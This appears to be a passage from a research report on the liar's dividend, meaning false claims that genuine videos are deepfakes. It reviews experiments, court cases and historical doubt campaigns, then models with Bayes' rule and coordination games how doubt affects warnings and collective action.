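Grohmann, Halle and Appel did find a liar's dividend for video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They recruited 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched genuine footage of one of two American state legislators slurring a speech and was told that the legislator was allegedly drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the legislator either called the video a deepfake or apologized.

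The two legislators scored 4.39 and 4.07 for leadership ability on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The claim also made people more inclined to think that the video had been manipulated. Their average rating rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one video and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided".

A gap of more than a point in leadership ratings is large, but the denial may have raised the ratings or the apology may have lowered them, since a legislator who apologizes has accepted an embarrassing accusation. The experiment cannot separate these effects because no group saw the legislator stay silent. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 points of the overall 1.22-point difference came through the belief that the video was manipulated. The damage from admitting fault is an obvious possible explanation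 for the rest.

The two studies are more compatible than they look. Calling a video fake usually gained a politician little compared with staying silent, but a lot compared with apologizing. A politician choosing between apology and denial therefore has a reason to lie even if few people believe the lie. This supports the third premise better than the second.

Neither study shows how well such denials work today. Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, and realistic AI video has since become much more common, which probably makes a denial easier to believe. Their German participants also had little reason to feel loyal to either American legislator.

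### When someone else calls it fake

A politician who denies a real recording risks a backlash if someone proves it genuine. Goldstein and Lohn point out that staff, supporters or anonymous accounts can call the recording fake instead. That lowers the politician's risk, though the claim may attract less attention. They suspect people would most readily believe a messenger who seems objective.

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested an accusation of that kind. They showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union official, promoting the EU's climate plan, the Green Deal. Some participants read a fabricated fact-check saying either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake made by the "climate lobby". They read it immediately after the video or three days later, and a control group read no fact-check.

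Both versions lowered the video's credibility by about the same amount. Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, yet it did just as much damage. An accusation can evidently make people doubt a recording even if they also doubt the accuser. The effect was still present after three days, and a fact-check that arrived three days late also worked. (The size of the effect is a little uncertain, because two groups that had received identical treatment up to that point also differed significantly in the first round.)

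Support for the Green Deal did not change, which makes sense because people's views on climate policy rest on much more than one speech. Doubt could matter more to a resident who has only one video of a flood to go on when deciding whether to evacuate. But the experiment measured credibility and policy preference, so its results don't show whether this is true.

Third parties can also use a claim of fakery against the person in a recording. In 2019, a claim that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped prompt a failed coup.

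### A failed denial in Sudan

In July 2023, three months into Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed on X that AI had generated a leaked recording of him talking with other political figures. Investigations found that the recording was authentic. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on the post. Of these, 91.4 percent expressed distrust of Ardol's claim, 1.9 percent expressed trust and 2.9 percent expressed uncertainty.

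Many commenters gave reasons, most commonly that AI could not have produced the recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Others said Ardol already had a bad reputation or told him to stand by his words. A few thought he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking. The argument about overlapping voices relied on the limits of AI tools in 2023, so it would be weaker against the same denial today.

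These commenters were not necessarily good at telling real recordings from fake ones. Mohamed also examined 106 comments on a March 2024 post containing an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, apparently discussing an attack on civilians. Of these, 82.1 percent expressed distrust of the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. More often, commenters objected to the person who had posted it. Some believed the recording was real and argued that the orders in it were justified. Distrust protected many of these people from the post's message but didn't help them recognize the fake.

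Denial worked better when many people wanted to believe it. Early in the war, army supporters spread a rumor that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead, and dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated. In a survey by the fact-checking group Beam Reports, which Mohamed cites, 378 respondents had seen a video of him after hearing the rumor. Of these, 47.4 percent distrusted the video or were unsure about it.

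Comments are weak evidence of what a population believes. The most-liked ones mainly show what the most active users approved of, and the platform's algorithm influences who sees a post. Nobody asked the commenters whether they believed the recording, so Mohamed had to infer it, using a "distrusting" label that covered doubts about both the footage and the accompanying claims. The 91.4 percent is therefore a share of popular comments, and we can't read it as the share of Sudanese people who rejected the denial. Commenting is a behavior, but a comment accusing Ardol of lying does not show that he lost any power or support.

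### Slowing a court without persuading it

U.S. courts have a procedure for deciding whether evidence is genuine, and false claims of fakery have not done well there. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's self-driving feature, the company's lawyers argued that videos of Elon Musk's past remarks about safety could be deepfakes. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reports that the argument failed. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), a summary of a talk by the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, describes courts rejecting unsupported claims of this kind. It also cites a January 2026 survey in which 98 percent of more than 900 federal judges had never faced a deepfake challenge.

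The survey of judges is more useful here than another survey of belief because it provides evidence of what institutions did. But it will miss cases where a lawyer left out a genuine video to avoid paying for experts to defend it. Juries may also behave differently from judges. A researcher interviewed by the University of Colorado Boulder worries that repeated claims of fakery will lead jurors to give authentic footage "little or no weight".

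Challenging evidence can also help the person who does it, even if nobody is convinced. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines this problem at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes and other mass atrocities. Dashti uses *synthetic doubt* for the objection that a piece of digital evidence may be AI-generated or AI-altered. For example, a commander shown on video giving an unlawful order might say that someone cloned his voice. The judges then have to decide how closely to examine the video before they know whether he is lying.

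His objection can help him even if the video is real. Examining the video may delay the trial. If the original file has disappeared, as often happens with footage from a war, the judges may exclude the video or admit it but give it less weight. Raising the objection takes almost no effort, while answering it may require the original device, records from a social media platform, specialist software and expert testimony. Messaging apps also strip out identifying data and platforms delete violent footage, which leaves innocent gaps in a file's history and makes the objection harder to answer.

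Dashti proposes that the side offering a video first explain where it came from and how investigators preserved it. The objector would then have to give a specific reason for doubt, such as inconsistent versions or an unexplained edit. Saying that AI can fake videos would not be enough. The judges would order further checks only after the objector gave a specific reason, and in proportion to how much the video matters to the case.

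A stricter rule would be unjust in a different way. If judges investigated only after the accused had proved that a video was fake, a poor defendant without access to the original file could not challenge a forgery. The ICC's founding treaty also forbids shifting the burden of proof onto the accused. Dashti would therefore require the objector to give a reason but not proof, and would ask for less when the other side holds the relevant files.

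His article is a legal analysis and does not measure how often any of this happens. No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, so the delays he describes are still a prediction.

American rule-makers have considered a similar filter. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), a draft Rule 901(c) would require the challenger to offer enough evidence to support a finding that an item is a deepfake. The side relying on the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not approved the draft, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that the committee has not agreed to publish it for public comment. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed.

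### Tobacco, climate and the value of delay

Companies were using doubt to delay action long before deepfakes. In January 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies ran a statement in hundreds of newspapers questioning the research and promising to fund more of it. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contained the line "Doubt is our product." In this report's terms, the companies were keeping the government's response threshold high. They could do this by arguing that the evidence did not yet justify action, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe.

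The industry was losing the scientific argument by then. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and by the end of the 1960s most Americans agreed. Yet Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009. Opponents of climate policy used a similar approach. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a communications plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to "understand" the uncertainties in climate science.

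It is hard to say how much of the delay came from manufactured doubt, because both industries also had money, lobbyists and many workers whose jobs were at stake. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but the Senate had already voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, a position senators could hold without doubting the science.

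Doubts about smoking and climate research were also easier to sustain than a false claim about one recording, because the research contains real uncertainties that can take years to resolve, whereas investigators can sometimes authenticate a video in a day. But how long a denial has to last depends on the decision it is meant to delay. Tobacco companies needed decades, while someone who wants to stop an evacuation may need people to doubt a genuine video for only a few hours. The denial will have worked even if everyone accepts the video the next morning.

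## When distrust leads people to better sources

A resident who doubts a video of smoke over the refinery can look for a better source, such as the fire department. If doubt usually leads people to better sources, it could protect them from false warnings without making them miss true ones. The best evidence that doubt can lead people to better sources comes from a German newspaper, where researchers tracked what readers did after a quiz showed them how poorly they recognized AI-generated pictures.

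### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran the experiment with Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a respected German national daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The other group saw similar but real pictures and had to say which countries they came from. People answered 28 percent of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88 percent of the geography questions.

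The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news by 0.1. In July, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results that let readers compare the drop in trust across six sources.

| Source | Average trust after the geography quiz (0 to 3) | Effect of the AI quiz, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.91 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.05 |
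| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.06 |

(The 0.1 figure is for an average of all six. People's averages vary less than their individual ratings, so the same small drop looks larger.)

These readers' stated trust showed a general distrust. They lowered their rating of a newspaper they rated almost perfectly by about as much as their rating of TikTok. The drop was tiny, about 0.02 points on the three-point scale for SZ.

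Yet in the first three days, the AI group visited SZ's site 2.5 percent more often than the geography group, or about a third of an extra visit per person. This comparison covers the roughly 6,000 participants whom the researchers could link to their activity on the site. The difference shrank steadily and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, roughly 4.1 percent of subscribers in the geography group had canceled, compared with 2.9 percent in the AI group.

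Campante and colleagues explain how people could trust a newspaper less and use it more. In their model, readers want accurate information, and every outlet's reports contain some error. AI fakes add error to every outlet, but they add less to outlets that check their material. Suppose a newspaper's error rises from 1 to 2 while that of an unchecked social media feed rises from 3 to 7. The newspaper has become less accurate, so readers are right to trust it less. But its advantage over the feed has grown from 2 points to 5, which gives them more reason to read it.

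The model fits the results, but it assumes that people who lose confidence in the news start comparing sources, whereas someone with reality apathy would stop. It probably also helped that SZ gave the quiz itself, so readers learned about the problem from an organization that offered a solution. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper. The effect on visits appeared mainly among people who found the quiz hard, which fits the explanation, but the researchers did not randomly assign difficulty. A February 2026 survey of a different sample, presented as evidence on longer-run effects, found no effect on concern or trust.

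A second trial could show whether the result holds up. Campante and colleagues (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, planned to divide about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three equal groups in September 2025. One group would get an email with an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another would get an email with an unrelated SZ story, and the third would get no email. This design separates the effect of learning about deepfakes from the effect of hearing from the newspaper. Neither the trial's registration nor the July 2026 presentation includes results from it.

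### People with no newspaper to turn to

About 94 percent of the people who took the quizzes subscribed to SZ. They were already paying for a source they trusted before anyone reminded them about deepfakes. Many people who see a doubtful clip have no such source, and the experiment gives little reason to think that doubt would lead them to find one.

Even among people with some connection to SZ, the extra visits came from those who already read it a lot. Heavy readers averaged 11.5 visits a day over the period before and after the quiz, and the quiz added about a quarter of a visit a day. Light readers averaged about one visit every three days, and the quiz barely changed how often they visited. The retention results are too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed. Before the experiment, Campante and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, wrote that they could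 not predict how the groups would differ, so another study needs to confirm this pattern.

The effect may extend to a wider group of people, since the increase in visits was clearer among readers with little interest in politics. Their concern about misinformation also rose more. They may have thought less about the problem before the quiz. But they were still mostly SZ subscribers.

Adena and colleagues offered a newsletter from The Conversation to British adults, most of whom had no such tie to the outlet. Labeling the article's image as AI-generated did not significantly change sign-ups. The comparison is loose, because the label drew attention to the outlet's own use of AI, whereas SZ's quiz was about fakes in general.

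Visits and subscriptions are actual behavior, which makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but they don't show how people respond to warnings. Someone who reads SZ more often might hear about a flood sooner. Nobody measured whether the quiz made readers more likely to believe a flood warning or leave home because of one.

### How much a video can still prove

The heavy readers relied more on an institution because they had failed to judge pictures themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of reliance is new and how much people lose when they can no longer take a video at face value.

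Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's definition, under which a signal carries information about an event if the signal is more likely when the event happens than when it doesn't. Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the debate, *Deepfakes*, describes Fallis's analogy with coral snakes, whose red, yellow and black stripes signal venom. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes become more common, the stripes become a weaker sign of venom, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

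The same reasoning applies to the refinery. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a fire on a given evening, and a convincing video appears on half of the evenings with a fire and on 0.5 percent of those without one. By Bayes' theorem, a resident who sees such a video should think there is about a 50 percent chance of a fire. If easily made fakes raise the share of fire-free evenings with a video from 0.5 to 5 percent, the chance falls to about 9 percent. A resident may then reasonably ignore the video because it has become weaker evidence. Some of the missed warnings that the paralysis hypothesis predicts would therefore come from people reasoning correctly, not from irrationality or apathy.

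But the calculation depends on who posts the video. If the fire department also posts footage on half of the evenings with a fire, but mistakenly does so on only 0.05 percent of evenings without one, the resident who sees its video should be about 91 percent sure there is a fire. Fakes on anonymous accounts do not change that number unless people can also fake the department's account or fool its staff. Fallis's argument therefore supports selective distrust as much as it supports pessimism.

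The argument is also about what people are justified in believing, and they may not adjust their beliefs so carefully. *Real Fakes*, a paper on online misinformation, points out that fakes can undermine knowledge even when people's beliefs are still true. It suggests that changes in belief probably matter more in practice, since beliefs are what influence behavior.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is more worried about testimony, the source of most of what anyone knows. Relying on testimony is reasonable partly because speakers fear getting a reputation for lying or incompetence. Rini argues that recordings strengthen this fear in two ways. They correct false statements after the fact, as when a June 1972 tape showed that Richard Nixon had lied about the Watergate cover-up. They also deter false statements, because anyone who describes a public event knows that someone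 may have filmed it. Rini calls this role of recordings an *epistemic backstop* and thinks the deterrence matters more than the corrections.

A plant manager who is tempted to deny a leak today has to worry that a worker filmed it. If the manager could dismiss any video as a deepfake, that worry would shrink, and official statements would become less reliable just as people came to depend on them more. This is a serious problem for the protection hypothesis, because turning from videos to trusted sources helps only if those sources stay honest.

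People have known for decades that photos can be altered, and they haven't stopped trusting one another, but Rini argues that deepfakes differ in several ways. For example, a doubter could once ask for a second recording from another angle, which was hard to fake, but someone with the right software can now generate that recording too. Rini admits that her predictions are speculative. Claims of fakery mostly failed against video in experiments by Schiff and colleagues, which suggests that the backstop hasn't collapsed, but much of the evidence on false denials predates the spread of realistic AI video.

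Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, compares watching a video to reading a thermometer, rejecting Rini's premise that it is like seeing the event for oneself. A person who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, tested and maintained it, usually without thinking about them. Similarly, a viewer relies on the people who film, edit and publish videos to follow certain rules. Deepfakes break those rules, as misleading edits and false captions already did, so they make videos less reliable without changing the basic reason for trusting them.

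His main evidence is historical. In 1869, after the photographer William Mumler went on trial over pictures that supposedly showed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could now trust a photograph. In the 1880s, American journalists often added false details to make their stories more colorful, and "fake" was a neutral word for this. By the late 1890s they saw themselves as professionals committed to facts, and the word had become an insult. Photography changed later, and one photographer still openly defended faking in a 1902 speech. News photographers won trust by making a similar commitment to the truth and calling colleagues who altered pictures "fakers", without needing cameras that were harder to misuse.

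This history suggests that a permanent collapse of trust is less likely, but it is less reassuring about the near future. The change took decades, and at least one New York newspaper was still printing staged composite pictures in the 1920s. It also worked on people who had jobs and reputations to lose, and someone posting anonymously doesn't risk either. Habgood-Coote's case partly relied on the poor quality of deepfakes in 2022, which is now out of date, but his argument about social practices doesn't depend on it.

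The two philosophers disagree more about how much has been lost than about what to do, since on either view a person who doubts a video needs someone reliable to ask. Rini argues that people are losing an independent check on what others say and will have to rely on reputations instead. Habgood-Coote argues that people were always relying on others, and that the task is to make those others follow good rules.

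### Whether people can tell whom to trust

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper, has since developed the idea into a broader argument that people are not gullible. He says people compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. In his account, they usually reject surprising claims unless they have good reason to accept them.

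This is good news about people's ability to protect themselves, but it weakens the case for encouraging more distrust. If people already reject most false claims, extra suspicion will mostly lead them to reject more true ones. Tulin and colleagues found a similar effect. Their video about AI disinformation made people more inclined to call news fake, but no better at telling which news was fake.

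In *The Evolution of Testimony*, Michaelian doubts that vigilance matters so much. Drawing on research into how people detect lies, he argues that communication is reliable mostly because speakers are honest. If he is right, Rini's backstop becomes more important, because listeners could not easily make up for a decline in honesty by being more careful.

In experiments by the Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, people met in groups and then played games in which each could cooperate with a partner or take advantage of them. Those who said that most people can be trusted were better at predicting who would cooperate. Yamagishi's explanation is that trusting people deal with more strangers, sometimes get cheated and learn from it, while distrustful people avoid the risk and never learn. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are good at judging others can trust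 them with less risk. Judging a partner after a conversation is also quite different from judging a news source. But if Yamagishi's explanation does apply to news, someone who gives up on all of it also loses the chance to notice which outlets are consistently right.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else, rather than to maximize trust. This requires judging whether a particular person or institution is honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. By that standard, the extra visits to SZ are a good outcome only because SZ is a careful newspaper. If a conspiracy channel gave its followers the same quiz, showed them that they cannot recognize fakes, and persuaded them to rely on the channel, the traffic data would look the same.

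### The Pentagon image and the WhatsApp rumors

Two false warnings show how credulity can cause harm. On May 22, 2023, an AI-generated picture of smoke rising beside a building said to be the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes. The timing suggests that some traders or trading programs reacted to the picture, though nobody has shown how many believed it.

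Local officials did the most to stop the story. The Arlington County Fire Department, which serves the area, announced that there had been no explosion, and the Pentagon's police force confirmed this. People who study images also noticed that the building in the image did not look like the Pentagon and that parts of a fence blurred together. A good fake made today would probably not have those flaws.

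The absence of other evidence would still be a clue. Habgood-Coote discusses reasoning described by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg: "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". An explosion at the Pentagon would produce hundreds of photos and calls from witnesses within minutes, so a single picture should make people suspicious. This check requires no skill at spotting fakes, but it takes a few minutes, and some traders lose money by waiting.

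The usual sign of a good source had become unreliable. One of the accounts that shared the picture called itself Bloomberg Feed and displayed a blue check mark, though it had no connection to the news agency. Twitter used to give these marks to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but by then it was selling them. A careful user who distrusted anonymous accounts and trusted verified ones could have believed the picture for that reason.

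Rumors had far worse consequences in India in 2018, when mobs killed at least 20 people after messages, many of them on WhatsApp, warned that strangers were kidnapping children. On July 1, a crowd in the village of Rainpada, in Maharashtra state, beat five men to death. Most of the messages and videos did not involve AI. One widely shared video came from a child-safety campaign in Karachi, Pakistan, but someone had cut off the ending, which showed that the kidnapping was staged.

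Many of the safeguards that worked against the Pentagon picture were missing. The messages traveled through private, encrypted groups, where fact-checkers and officials could not see them. They came from relatives and neighbors, whom people usually have good reason to trust. Goldberg's check was also less useful, because a villager might not expect a nearby kidnapping attempt to appear in the news.

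Officials tried to correct the rumors, with mixed results. In Tripura state, the local government hired a man to travel between villages and tell people the stories were false, and a crowd killed him too. In part of Telangana state, the police chief Rema Rajeshwari assigned officers to individual villages, where they got to know the residents and warned them about the rumors before any violence started. The area reported no such killings. Without a comparison group, we can't say the officers prevented any, but residents at least knew the person telling them not to believe the messages.

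WhatsApp responded by labeling forwarded messages and limiting users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. The limit slowed rumors without relying on people to judge evidence differently, but it would slow true warnings as well.

The mobs believed the messages but distrusted the strangers who said they were innocent, and in Tripura they distrusted the man sent to help them. Mercier argues that people often use false rumors to justify violence they already want to commit. That may explain some of the attacks, but many of the victims were passing strangers who had no earlier quarrel with their killers. Teaching villagers to be more distrustful in general might have made them doubt the video, but it might equally have made them more suspicious of outsiders and the police.

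### What makes distrust selective

Distrust can become selective only if a reliable source exists. SZ's readers had one, but people in a town without a newspaper or a responsive local government may not. Telling them that videos are untrustworthy takes away some of their evidence without replacing it.

People also have to be able to recognize the source. The false Bloomberg account shows that sensible caution can lead people to the wrong conclusion when a signal of identity is unreliable. Technical provenance may help, but a record of where a file came from is useful only to people who know which origins to trust. The experience in Telangana suggests that personal acquaintance can also help people recognize sources on a small scale.

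Finally, the source has to answer before people decide. The time available depends more on the decision than on the rumor. A newspaper reader can wait until tomorrow to learn whether a political video is real, but a trader may act within seconds, and a crowd that has surrounded a stranger may not wait for the police. Even if residents trust the fire department, it is too slow if it needs two hours to confirm a real leak and they have one hour to get out.

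Meeting these conditions makes selective distrust possible but does not guarantee it. SZ's light readers already knew a reliable newspaper and could reach it, but the quiz did not make them visit it more often. The heavy readers who did visit more often already checked it several times a day.

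## How doubt changes decisions, alone and in groups

Someone who has found a trustworthy source still has to decide what to do, sometimes before it has reported anything. Probability theory shows how much a rise in the number of fakes should change that decision. Game theory covers cases like an evacuation or a protest, where one person's best choice depends on what others do. Both describe what people would do if they reasoned well. The evidence on how people actually behave comes mostly from laboratory games played for money, none of which involved a real warning.

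### One resident and one video

Suppose a town lies below an old dam, and on a stormy night there is a 1 percent chance that the dam is failing. If it is, alarming footage appears online 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, such footage still appears 0.1 percent of the time, because somebody mislabels an old clip or plays a prank.

Out of 10,000 stormy nights, footage appears on 90 of the 100 when the dam fails and on about 10 of the 9,900 when it doesn't. A resident who sees footage should therefore think there is about a 90 percent chance of a failure. Fakes weaken that evidence, as Fallis argued. If they raise the share of safe nights with footage to 5 percent, or 495 nights, only 90 of the 585 nights with footage are real emergencies, and her belief should fall to about 15 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answers:

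P(failing | footage) = r·h / [r·h + (1 − r)·f]

Here r is the chance, before anyone sees footage, that the dam is failing (0.01), h is the chance of footage if it is failing (0.9), and f is the chance of footage if it isn't (0.001 or 0.05).

On a night without footage, the chance of a failure is about 0.1 percent, almost the same as before fakes appeared, because fakes add clips without removing real ones.

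What the resident should do also depends on what is at stake. Let C be the cost of a precaution and L the loss it would prevent. If she acts, she pays C whether or not the dam fails. If she doesn't, she loses L with probability p, an expected loss of p·L. She should therefore act if:

p > C / L

(This assumes that the precaution works completely and that she cares only about average losses. Someone who dreads a large loss would act at a lower probability.)

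Two shop owners each have $10,000 of stock that a flood would ruin. One can carry it upstairs for $500, a cost-to-loss ratio of 0.05. The other has no upstairs and would have to pay $5,000 to truck it out of town, a ratio of 0.5. If footage indicates a 90 percent chance of a flood, both should act. If it indicates a 15 percent chance, the expected loss is about $1,500, so the first owner should still spend $500, but the second should not spend $5,000.

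The second owner should stop acting on footage once it appears on more than about 0.9 percent of safe nights, while the first should keep acting on it until the figure passes 17 percent. So as fakes become more common, expensive precautions stop being worthwhile well before cheap ones do.

The second owner's refusal might be protection or paralysis, depending on how common fakes are. If footage appears on 5 percent of safe nights, trucking the stock away after every clip would cost about $2.9 million over the 10,000 nights and save $900,000, so ignoring the clips protects her. If the true figure is still 0.1 percent and she only believes it is 5 percent, acting would cost about $500,000 to save the same $900,000, and her doubt costs her roughly $400,000. She would apply the decision rule correctly in both cases, but in the second she would be wrong about the number of fakes, which few people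 have a good way to estimate.

### A second source, and the time to find one

Bayes' rule also shows how much a second source helps. Before any footage, the odds of a failure are 1 to 99. When f is 5 percent, each independent clip multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18. One clip makes them 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 percent, and a second makes them 324 to 99, or about 77 percent. With two clips, the second shop owner should call the truck.

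A second clip adds no evidence if the same forger would be as likely to post it as real witnesses would. If the forger would post a second clip only half of the time, the resident's estimate is about 25 percent. Ten clips that might come from one source can therefore be weaker evidence than two from people who could not have coordinated.

Looking for a second source takes time. Suppose the second shop owner could learn the truth for certain by waiting for the county's engineers, but some of her stock would be ruined before they answered. She would then pay for the truck only if the danger was real, so waiting is better than doing nothing as long as the stock she could still save is worth more than the truck's $5,000 cost. In general, this holds when the share of stock ruined during the wait is less than 1 − C/L, which is half in her case.

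If the water would arrive in twenty minutes and the engineers need two hours, their answer will come too late for her to use. She has to decide from the first clip, and at 15 percent she should stay put. That is the right decision on average, but in about one case in seven she loses everything in the shop. With more time, the same doubt would only have delayed her.

### When seven of ten must act

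Now suppose that ten neighbors can hold back the water with sandbags, but only if at least seven turn up. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of acting on a true warning, they succeed 98.7 percent of the time. If doubt lowers each person's chance to 60 percent, they succeed only 38 percent of the time, so a 30-point drop for each person lowers the group's chance of success by about 60 points.

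The same requirement also keeps groups from acting on false warnings. If doubt lowers each person's chance of acting on a false warning from 60 to 30 percent, the chance that seven turn up falls from 38 to 1 percent. How these gains and losses compare depends heavily on how many people have to act.

| People who must act, out of ten | Each acts with probability 0.9 | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.3 |
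|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 98.8% | 61.7% |
| 7 | 98.7% | 38.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

Doubt lowers the group's chance of responding to a true warning from the first column of percentages to the second, and to a false warning from the second to the third. When three people are enough, doubt barely reduces responses to true warnings but prevents more than a third of responses to false ones. When all ten must act, doubt prevents almost all responses to true warnings, and the group rarely responds to false ones even without it.

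This is unfortunate because many useful responses, such as building a levee, need most of a community, while a few people who believe an accusation can do a lot of damage, for example by starting a lynching.

### Knowing that others know

The calculation treats each neighbor's decision as independent, but real neighbors' decisions depend on what they expect others to do. A man who is sure the dam is failing may stay home if he expects only three others to come, since four people can't hold the levee.

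In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) describes coordination problems, in which each person wants to join a group action only if others join too. For a message to get people to act together, each person must receive it, know that the others received it, know that the others know this about everyone else, and so on. Game theorists call a fact known in this way *common knowledge*.

Chwe gives the example of two co-workers on a crowded bus. A friend on the sidewalk shouts an invitation to a drink, which each would accept only if the other did. Both may hear the invitation, but if one can't see whether the other noticed, he stays on the bus. Even if he sees his colleague look up, he may stay on because he isn't sure she knows that he heard. Both know all they need to about the drink and lack only information about each other.

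In a later essay, *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015), Chwe describes a field study by the political scientist Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. An audio soap opera against violence toward women had no significant effect on people who heard it at home on a CD player, but it affected the attitudes of people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. This fits Chwe's theory, but the evidence comes from one community and concerns attitudes rather than actions. People who listened together may also have discussed the program, and discussion could have persuaded them even without common knowledge.

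Chwe considered Facebook and Twitter major sources of common knowledge, because someone thinking about going to a march could easily see that other people knew about it. This only works if those people are real. A resident who suspects that bots wrote the comments under a flood warning can't use them to judge what her neighbors know, even if she believes the warning.

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein gave an extreme example of the harm a little doubt of this kind can do, called the *electronic mail game*. The original is abstract, but we can picture the players as two managers of floodgates on opposite banks of a river. Both towns are safe if both managers open their gates during a flood. A manager who opens her gates alone harms her own town more than joint action would have helped it. Only the first manager can detect a flood, and she usually detects none.

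When she does, her computer sends a message to the second manager's computer, which confirms it automatically. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each manager then sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

If the second manager receives nothing, he assumes there is no flood and keeps his gate closed. Suppose the first manager has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message was lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or it arrived and his confirmation was lost, which had a 0.99 percent chance. It is slightly more likely that he received nothing and will keep his gate closed, so she should keep hers closed too.

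Now suppose the second manager gets no answer to his confirmation. Either it never arrived, which leaves the first manager in the position just described, or her reply was lost. Again the first explanation is slightly more likely, so he keeps his gate closed. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Neither manager ever opens a gate, although after a few messages both are certain of the flood and know that the other is too.

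We shouldn't expect people to behave like this. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine someone with seventeen messages on the screen holding back. But the result doesn't depend on the details of his setup. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic timing and to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, so neither waits for the other's confirmation, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. One alert sent to every phone in a county resembles the mediator, while a warning that residents forward to one another resembles Rubinstein's computers. A recipient who dismisses a genuine message as fake has the same effect as a lost message, and that could easily happen more than 1 percent of the time.

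### A grain of doubt about the neighbors

*Global games* model this more realistically, because the players have slightly different impressions of the same situation. Morris and Shin (2000) begin *Global Games* with Carlsson and van Damme's simple example of two investors. The payoffs could equally describe two farmers deciding whether to spend the night stacking sandbags.

| | The other farmer acts | The other farmer stays home |
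|---|---|---|
| She acts | θ | θ − 1 |
| She stays home | 0 | 0 |

The number θ stands for how worthwhile the work is. If both farmers know that θ is above 1, each should act regardless of the other. If it is below 0, neither should. Between 0 and 1, each should act only if the other does, so both acting and both staying home are stable outcomes.

Suppose each farmer sees only a private estimate of θ with a small random error. A farmer with an estimate below 0 stays home. A farmer whose estimate is barely above 0 thinks there is almost an even chance that the other's estimate is below 0. Her average payoff from acting would be about −0.5, so she stays home too. A farmer with a slightly higher estimate then has reason to worry that the other will stay home, and the same reasoning carries over to successively higher estimates.

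It stops at 0.5. A farmer with exactly that estimate expects an even chance of working alone, so acting is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to her. Similar reasoning from the top down shows that everyone with an estimate above 0.5 acts. This cutoff is the only equilibrium, and it stays at 0.5 no matter how small the errors are. Morris and Shin remark that a "grain of doubt" about the other player's behavior has large consequences.

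If θ is 0.4, for example, both farmers would gain from acting together, but they will probably stay home even if both estimate θ accurately. Each worries that the other won't act, and this worry raises their response threshold without weakening the evidence about the flood.

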